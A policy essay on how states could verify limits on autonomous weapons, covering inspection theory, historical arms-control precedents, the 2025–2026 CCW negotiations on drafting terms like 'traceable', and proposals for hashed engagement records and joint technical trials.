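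A disclosure rule would not help a company that lost business because the buyer disliked what it had disclosed. Anthropic had written its restrictions into its contract, and Henderson described its conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement". A competitor could train similar refusals into its model without mentioning them and avoid a confrontation, at least until the model refused something during an operation. The buyer would then have a far more serious objection, because the restriction really would have been hidden. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a group of former US officials warned after the ruling that it would "threaten all defense contractors".

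To protect companies in this position, governments would have to publish a standard in advance that states which restrictions a supplier must build in and which it may add. A supplier that met the standard could then disclose a checkpoint or a limit on firing without risking its contract. This would not have resolved the dispute over Claude, because the two sides disagreed about what the standard should be.

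A national rule also applies only within that country. An American company that had to open its firing system to inspectors would still compete for exports with Turkish or Chinese manufacturers that did not have to. Treaty members could follow the chemical convention and refuse to trade armed drones with countries outside the treaty. That might work for finished weapons, which are recognisable and have few large buyers, but it would not work for the cheap civilian computers inside them, which anyone can order from a reseller.

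## Why states would accept or refuse inspection

A government may have the legal right to open its weapons to inspectors and still decide not to. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a compliant state can have good reason to refuse, even though refusing makes it look guilty, because the access that proves its compliance can also expose its weaknesses.

### How much access is safe

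Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which could secretly build up its arms while the other watches. If spies and satellites can see enough, as spies could with the battleships of the 1920s, the two states can agree on limits without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in. They must have enough access to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the second state would rather use what it learns to attack or win an arms race than keep the agreement.

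```
An agreement with inspections is possible only if:

least access that deters cheating  ≤  most access that is safe to give
```

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state would lose nothing by granting all the access its rival wanted. A device that protects secrets may therefore do more for a treaty than one that detects more violations. However, Coe and Vaynman assume that a state cannot gain much by cheating before its rival notices and responds. This assumption suits missiles better than software, because a state that could switch thousands of drones to autonomous attack with one update might gain a great deal before its rival responded.

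Iraq is an example of a state that refused inspectors access even though it didn't have the weapons they were looking for. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it had repeatedly obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him.

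The United States was trying to bring about Saddam Hussein's overthrow when Iraq was refusing inspection requests. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

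The INF talks show that changing the inspection method can make an agreement possible. The United States dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place and asked for access to only one missile plant, where a sensor would identify the banned missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals objected more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

### Drones and headquarters software

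In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapon technologies to find out which ones make this conflict between proof and secrecy worst. They looked at how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. The second matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

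| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear power shows why it matters how much else an inspection reveals. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But a visit to the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also thought inspections would give the Soviets less reason to attack, by letting them confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

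Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the worst group for arms control because military and civilian models often look the same and both have many uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to make an even finer distinction, between two military uses of the same aircraft. Inspectors visiting a drone unit could also learn where it is based, how its radios resist jamming and how many drones it has left.

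But the second variable depends partly on which parts of a weapon inspectors open. A drone's missile release has only one use, even if the drone itself has a dozen, so Mittelsteadt's open zones could make inspecting a drone more like inspecting an enrichment plant. This would not work for a drone that attacks by flying into its target, because it has no missile release to inspect.

Headquarters software is harder to inspect. It has no outward form to examine, and the same program might summarise fuel reports in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon. It also draws on intelligence, troop positions and plans, so its logs could reveal the war plan to an inspector. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that monitoring them reveals less. This would work for the centre that trains a model, but a state cannot separate headquarters software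 from the military data it exists to process. A state could more safely let inspectors examine the single point where the headquarters sends approved targets to the weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail for these reasons, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A duty of human command is a rule of this kind. They acknowledge that, under such rules, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

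Another reason for caution is that, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A drone that has to wait for an order while an enemy jams its link is similarly vulnerable.

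### An illustration with numbers

In a simplified model with invented numbers, a state would gain 10 points from mutual restraint. It agrees to inspections if this gain exceeds the harm from what it discloses plus its expected loss from a rival's undetected cheating. It would lose 20 points if a rival cheated undetected, and inspectors would miss cheating 60% of the time with low access, 25% with medium access and 5% with high access.

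| Access | Disclosure cost | Expected loss from cheating | Total | Total if disclosure costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: engagement records only | 1 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Medium: open zones as well | 4 | 5 | **9** | 13 |
| High: all the software | 11 | 1 | 12 | 23 |

Only medium access keeps the state's total loss below 10, so the state would reject both a weaker and a stricter scheme. If the loss from disclosure doubles, perhaps because war has broken out, it would reject all three. If engineers then develop a device, such as an information barrier, that cuts the disclosure loss under medium access from 8 to 3, the total falls to 8 and agreement is possible again.

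Both sides have to accept the same scheme, but they may value its effects differently. A state with more secrets might accept only low access while its rival insists on high access. States also differ in how much they gain from restraint. A state that valued this gain at 8 would refuse every scheme in the table, even if disclosure costs did not double.

### Reasons to accept

Iraq suffered greatly because it could not show that it had no banned weapons. A state with sealed engagement records could refute a false accusation, and could release a record early if waiting months might be dangerous.

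A state may also accept inspection because it wants its rival inspected. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that compliance with the laws of war depended mainly on reciprocity. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". If a state's restraint depends on what it believes its enemy is doing, it has reason to want reliable evidence about that enemy.

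Accidents can also end restraint. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying to avoid bombing cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could set off similar retaliation, and there would be no pilot to explain the error. Governments that fear this have reason to keep a person in command and to be able to prove it. The proof would not guarantee that the other side held back, since it might still believe the operator meant to hit the target.

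Monitoring can itself cause alarm. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* warns that if a device reported every software change to inspectors, a routine improvement just before a conflict might look like a violation. A state that feared escalation might therefore prefer sealed records to real-time reporting.

### Reasons to refuse

Militaries want autonomous weapons mainly for their speed and resistance to jamming. In the illustration, these advantages lower the gain from restraint to below 10 and raise the loss from undetected cheating to above 20.

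States also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the navy feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop believing Britain could defend it. Frequent inspections of drones could likewise reveal to an enemy that a force was running out of them or that its autonomous software did not work.

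Inspectors from a neutral organisation could report only whether a state had complied, but Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust the organisation to report violations and to keep everything else secret. After the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, a government could reasonably doubt that such an organisation would keep its secrets.

A government that expects to pull ahead has less to gain from any limit. Daley argues that in advanced AI, a state that expects a lasting advantage will not want to warn its rivals, though a state that expects to fall behind will welcome the warning. Monitoring is most plausible when neither state is sure that a lead would last. That may be more true of drone warfare than of advanced AI, because armies copy each other's drones quickly.

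Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve, and that these opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Opposing aims do make bargaining harder, but adversaries can reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the INF Treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states are in conflict, yet both can still save the cost of an arms race if each can see that the other is complying.

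### How the balance differs between states

The leading military powers have the most secrets to lose and the most reason to hope for an advantage, but they also have the most to fear from a clash between them escalating, possibly to nuclear war. They might therefore accept narrow checks on who gives the order to fire long before they accept inspection of the AI that finds targets.

States' willingness to accept inspection may depend on timing. Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between enemies possible because each side becomes less sure what the other will do. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods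 as well as calmer ones.

States at war risk the most by disclosing information, because an enemy could use it within days. Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges under New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A state at war might still keep sealed records that it would not have to open until later. It would have the most reason to do so if its enemy also kept records, or if its allies required the records as a condition of delivering weapons.

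In the illustration, a state with no armed drones would lose almost nothing by disclosure, so it would favour the highest level of access for everyone. Its consent is easy to get, but inspectors would have nothing to examine. It might also change its mind if cheap autonomous drones offered protection against a stronger neighbour. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* points out that the more widely a weapon spreads, the more countries have to agree. During the Cold War, agreement between two countries was often enough.

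### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that software for finding violations in monitoring data can lead the inspected state to release less of that data, because the state fears the same software will find military secrets in it. The rival then has more doubt about compliance and asks for more access. Daley is writing about an agreement to declare large AI training runs, but the reasoning also applies to weapons.

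Suppose better analysis cuts the expected loss from cheating under medium access from 5 to 3 but raises the loss from disclosure from 4 to 8. The total rises from 9 to 11, and the state withdraws its consent even though monitoring has improved.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, made a similar argument earlier and explained when the danger arises. Better satellites should make agreements more likely, because they operate from outside the inspected state and a rival would use them with or without a treaty. For tools that need the inspected state's consent, much depends on "demonstrable control", the state's ability to limit what the tool collects and to check that the limit holds. A human inspector offers only partial control, since the host can confiscate notes but not memories. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution offers more. Old technology can be an advantage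 because both sides understand it. AI analysis offers little demonstrable control, so Vaynman expects it to make agreements less likely.

By the same test, Gubrud and Altmann's glass box does well, because its design is public and it gives the treaty body only hashes and times. An emissions sensor does worse, and logs from a headquarters do worst. Daley's objection is therefore a reason to prefer simple devices with a fixed output. He reaches a similar conclusion and wants inspected states to be able to verify what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. But he concedes that nobody has shown that this is possible against a hostile government.

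### Who decides how much is enough

In the illustration, a 25% chance of missing a violation is tolerable because the numbers add up to less than 10. Real governments have no such numbers. Gallagher (2019) argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that how much verification is enough depends on political beliefs, such as how dangerous the rival is and whether military superiority is useful.

In the 1960s, American strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin were content with "adequate" verification, a standard much like Nitze's. Officials in the Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because they believed even minor cheating could benefit the Soviet Union. Some demanded on-site inspections because they were confident Moscow would refuse, though Reagan himself hoped it would accept. A government that wanted no treaty on autonomous weapons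 could use the same tactic by demanding to read all of its rivals' targeting code.

Opponents can also use a real technical problem. Daley recalls that a state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed this possibility, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. In a debate about autonomous weapons, the two sides could argue in the same way about a second computer hidden in a drone. Tests could show how often inspectors would find one, but not how many missed computers a government should tolerate.

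Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents are a serious obstacle only because states refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy those opponents. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that opponents also deliberately made it harder to design acceptable verification. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a device that protects secrets could make a treaty possible, but Gallagher's finding suggests that the treaty's opponents would then object to another flaw.

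Both technology and political will have affected whether states accept inspection. New inspection methods removed an obstacle to the INF Treaty, but only once leaders on both sides wanted a deal. The public argument in the 1999 US debate over the nuclear test ban was about technical matters such as undetected foreign tests, but better detection would not have won over some opponents. Gallagher writes that some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, and that other opponents privately wanted the freedom to test again.

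### Bans without inspectors

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to classify 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no form of oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s none, and the 2010s two. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

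These figures, produced at a two-day research event in April 2026, show that states often sign agreements that lack oversight. Wan and colleagues consider such agreements fragile, but their count does not measure whether states keep them.

The ban on blinding lasers is the usual example of an unverified agreement that has held, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a success so far. The ban forbids lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but does not limit laser power. Vaynman and Volpe found that states rely on their own intelligence to check limits on laser weapons.

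The reasoning in the illustration also explains why a ban can work without inspection. An army that can already shoot enemy soldiers gains little by blinding them. If a rival's secret violation would harm a state by only 2, the state benefits from a ban without inspectors or disclosure as long as it values the ban at more than 2. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* finds more generally that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Autonomous drones that keep attacking when an enemy jams their links are valuable, and armies have already begun to use them, which makes a ban even harder.

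Violations of the two bans would also leave different evidence. Doctors could recognise a pattern of laser injuries to soldiers' eyes, but a drone strike causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the victims. Without inspectors or records, states would therefore be much less likely to notice that a rival had broken the rule.

The ban on cluster munitions shows what an agreement without inspectors can achieve against a weapon that armies value. Members must be open about destroying their stocks but don't have to accept formal inspections. According to Wan and colleagues, 111 states signed the treaty, and it has damaged the reputations of states that use the weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war.

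## What governments have agreed and where the talks are stuck

By December 2026, governments had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible agreement, but not on a treaty or any system for checking one another's weapons. The main talks take place under the CCW, which has 128 parties.

### How the consensus rule works

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, not by vote, so one state can block a decision that the other 127 want. An agreement on autonomous weapons needs consensus at several stages. A group of government experts must agree on its report, a conference of the parties must decide what to do with the report, and the parties must later adopt the finished text. A new protocol, which is a treaty attached to the CCW, would bind only the states that consented to it. A government that dislikes a protocol can therefore stay out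 of it, but can also stop the others from adopting it.

The expert group's last mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its legal nature. The group spent 30 days in formal session on this between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a draft in response to objections. Because any single delegation could block the report, he had reason to remove a phrase that a few states rejected, even if most wanted to keep it.

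### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

Four terms in the drafts bear directly on built-in transparency: predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan explained their purpose in early September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript that is not an official record. Pakistan said that people have to judge what a weapon will do before an attack, so its behaviour must be predictable and reliably match the prediction. It argued that nobody can properly investigate an attack or hold individuals to account afterwards unless the weapon was built to be traceable and explainable. Britain added, in the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, that "traceable" usually means that someone can reconstruct an AI system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs.

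The draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) contains none of the four words. At a consultation in January, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The chair then restored the words. The table tracks them through the later versions, using dates from the UN disarmament office's web page (UNODA, 2026).

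| Version | What it asked of the weapons |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | None of the four words, though states should ensure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limits |
| 7 July 2026, paragraph 39(c) | All four, with "adequately" before "predictable" and "reliable" |
| The chair's changes of August 2026 | All four, without "adequately", and covering the weapon's effects as well as its operation |
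| 3 September 2026, paragraph 39(c) | Predictable, reliable and traceable, but no longer explainable |
| 4 September 2026, final report | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |

Several military powers had objected, for different reasons. Russia said it did not understand how the concepts would apply in practice and could not accept them undefined. China wanted to keep only "reliable", to avoid interfering in countries' domestic affairs. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but did not know what the other two words would require of designers. Israel shared that doubt and added that the law of war does not demand certainty about a weapon's effects. The United States offered a version limited to reliability tests, tied to the existing rules on attacks.

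France, Turkey, Australia and Singapore wanted to restore the word "adequately" or something similar. Their case was strong, because no state could guarantee that machine-learning software will always behave predictably. The complaint about missing definitions was weaker, because states could have written them. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions on 3 September, including one of traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". A duty to do this would have come close to requiring engagement records, but states would not have had to show them to anyone.

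Chile, Nottingham University and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to the removal of "explainable". Britain had suggested the opposite compromise, keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable". The chair's choice was probably better for verification, because investigators can compare a record with other evidence, whereas an AI system's explanation of its output may be convincing but wrong.

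The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary includes the general requirement that people can understand the weapons but none of the four words, so it doesn't show how many of them remained in the adopted report. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

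### What the drafts say about checking

The December text does not require states to keep records of attacks, and it gives nobody the right to inspect a weapon or verify compliance. It encourages states to share their practices for legal reviews, in which each state determines whether a new weapon would be lawful, but sharing is voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. States must also investigate possible violations, but through their own internal mechanisms. Russia called even this an attempt to interfere in internal affairs, and the chair shortened the paragraph, as he explained on the morning of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript.

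France later said that the final report included "verification measures", by which it probably meant states' own reviews and tests. Just before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. According to the United Nations transcript, no other delegation spoke against this.

The chair also removed a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Turkey and Israel had objected that this law governs only the use of weapons. Some states rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph, and the chair feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing obligations. If a future treaty also left out this ban, keeping such a weapon in a depot would not be a violation, and the treaty body would have to wait until the weapon was used in an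 attack before it could find one.

The adopted text also lost the December text's request that states review a weapon again after any change, such as a software update, that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Pakistan said that such reviews mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia considered the provision redundant, and the United States could not accept the chair's wording. After the adoption, France listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that still needed work.

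### Two more years

The parties took up the report at a Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. During one week in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a treaty.

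Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The attempt failed on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Guardian attributes the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States.

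The parties instead asked the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The work will continue until 2028, and the group is to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The group will meet in March and August 2027.

This mandate goes a little further than the previous one, because the group now has to write an instrument and not just elements of one. But it postpones the main dispute and keeps the same rule for settling it. The Guardian points out that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

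### Why states disagree

Russia considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how.

The United States argued that parts of the draft misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. It asked for several more years of expert work, with more meetings and with subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. China supports new rules within the CCW if everyone agrees to them, but wants them to leave room for national regulation. China also joined Russia, the United States, Turkey and Israel in asking to replace "must" with "should" in several paragraphs of the draft.

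European governments are divided mainly over how hard to push for negotiations. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol because the technology is advancing fast and, in its view, more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. France was willing to negotiate but would accept another mandate if that was what everyone could support. Germany joined the September consensus and said that future negotiations must return to manufacture and stockpiling. Britain's priority was to preserve the consensus, and Italy also wanted to continue in the CCW. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would combine it with political commitments. This combination might suit verification, because states could try exchanging records under a political commitment before making the exchanges compulsory.

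Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is only a starting point. Ireland noted that the CCW's amended protocol on mines already contains technical design rules, such as the requirement that anti-personnel mines give a detector as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. This is a useful precedent for a command checkpoint because CCW parties have already agreed to rules on how a weapon must be built.

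The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to keep the existing elements and add to them. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Its delegate told the group that restating general law is not enough, because autonomous weapons raise problems that need specific rules. The proposed ban would be harder to verify than a duty of human command, because inspectors would have to find out what the closed recognition software can target.

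### Voting in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the subject in October 2026. These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they are not binding.

The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty that one state has blocked elsewhere. In 1996, India prevented consensus on the nuclear test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has still not come into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including India and the United States, have not done so. A majority could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, but the states whose weapons matter most would probably stay out. South Africa,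 which wants binding negotiations, and India, which wants more deliberation, both warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

### Three separate obstacles

States must agree on a rule before anyone can verify compliance with it. The chair recorded on 4 September that the description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function, but this description does not ban anything. The report also requires "control and human judgment", which, as Italy pointed out, people may exercise indirectly. Because the report does not require a person to order each attack, a treaty body could examine a complete set of engagement records and still not know whether they showed a violation.

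Governments also lack consensus on new binding law. Russia says it opposes such law because existing law is enough, and better ways of detecting violations would not answer that objection. They might matter more to governments that would accept limits if they could be sure their rivals were keeping them.

The mechanisms, including the glass box, are also untested, but engineers could start on trials without waiting for the diplomats.

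### What states could do without a treaty

States could begin by exchanging information, which even some reluctant governments favour. The United States told the parties in September that voluntary exchanges of practice would serve as a confidence-building and transparency measure. Britain thought exchanges about legal reviews could build confidence in the standards states apply. In 2025, Brazil submitted a paper on using a standard from the engineering association IEEE as a building block for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

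The exchanges would be most useful if states answered specific questions, such as what an operator must do to order an attack and how long the force keeps the records. Comparing the answers would help negotiators draft the missing rule. But other states could not check the answers, and the poor response to the Biological Weapons Convention's annual exchange suggests that many governments would not reply.

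States could also start using Altmann's idea of a trusted intermediary now. Two rivals could deposit the hashes of their engagement records with a neutral country, which would need little technical skill to store them. Each rival could avoid revealing how often its forces attack by using a hash tree and depositing only one code per day. It would hash each of the day's records, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only that code is left.

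```
record 1 → A
record 2 → B     hash(A, B) = E
record 3 → C
record 4 → D     hash(C, D) = F     hash(E, F) = daily code
```

The state deposits only the daily code, and does so even on days without attacks. To prove later that record 3 is genuine, it shows the intermediary that record, D and E, and the intermediary recalculates the code. For a day with 1,024 records, the state would need to show only ten other hashes. However, the state would have up to a day to fabricate a record, compared with only seconds in Gubrud and Altmann's system.

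Governments could require engagement records under their own laws or military regulations. The rules would specify what a record must contain, how soon the armed forces must hash it and how long they must keep it. India objected to the word "traceable", but in the same speech it proposed that states trace weapons and keep records of them throughout their life, so that terrorists cannot acquire them. This suggests that some states would accept record-keeping more readily than that word. Such records would show where a drone was and could help investigators determine who owned a wreck, but they would not show who ordered the drone's attacks. A government could ignore or repeal its own rules, but if it followed them, the engagement records would already exist when a treaty or an accusation made them useful.

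### Joint trials and the seismic experts

The best precedent for joint technical trials is the scientific work behind the nuclear test ban. In 1976, after Sweden proposed it, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect underground tests by sharing seismic data. The group did not have to decide whether a ban was desirable, so scientists from both sides of the Cold War could keep working while the political talks were stalled.

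The experts tested their system in three large trials. In 1984, they mainly exchanged measurements taken from seismic recordings, and in 1991 they added the recorded waveforms. The last trial began in 1995, during the treaty negotiations, and its network became the basis for the treaty's monitoring system.

A trial for autonomous weapons could use an unarmed drone built for the purpose, so no state would have to reveal a real weapon. One team would stage attacks and secretly let software order some of them. A second team, acting as inspectors, would try to identify those attacks from the engagement records and an inspection of the open zones. Britain and Norway played opposing roles in a similar way in their warhead exercise. The organisers would count the violations the inspectors missed and the lawful attacks they wrongly questioned, and note any secrets the inspectors learned.

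The trial would have to be fairly large. Inspectors who miss 14% of violations would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20 in a small trial:

```
0.86^20 = 0.049
```

With 60 staged violations, a perfect result would be similarly strong evidence that the inspectors miss no more than about 5%.

Seismologists had advantages that weapons inspectors would lack. Earthquakes gave them thousands of natural events to practise on, and their stations were useful to science with or without a treaty. A drone's owner could study the results of a trial and change the software to defeat the inspectors. The seismic group also worked for 20 years, far longer than a drone design lasts in wartime. Starting with the parts of the weapon that change least, such as the path from the operator's order to the missile, would therefore make sense.

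The CCW group could host the trials in one of the technical subgroups that the United States proposed, but creating one would require consensus. A few willing states could start the trials on their own.
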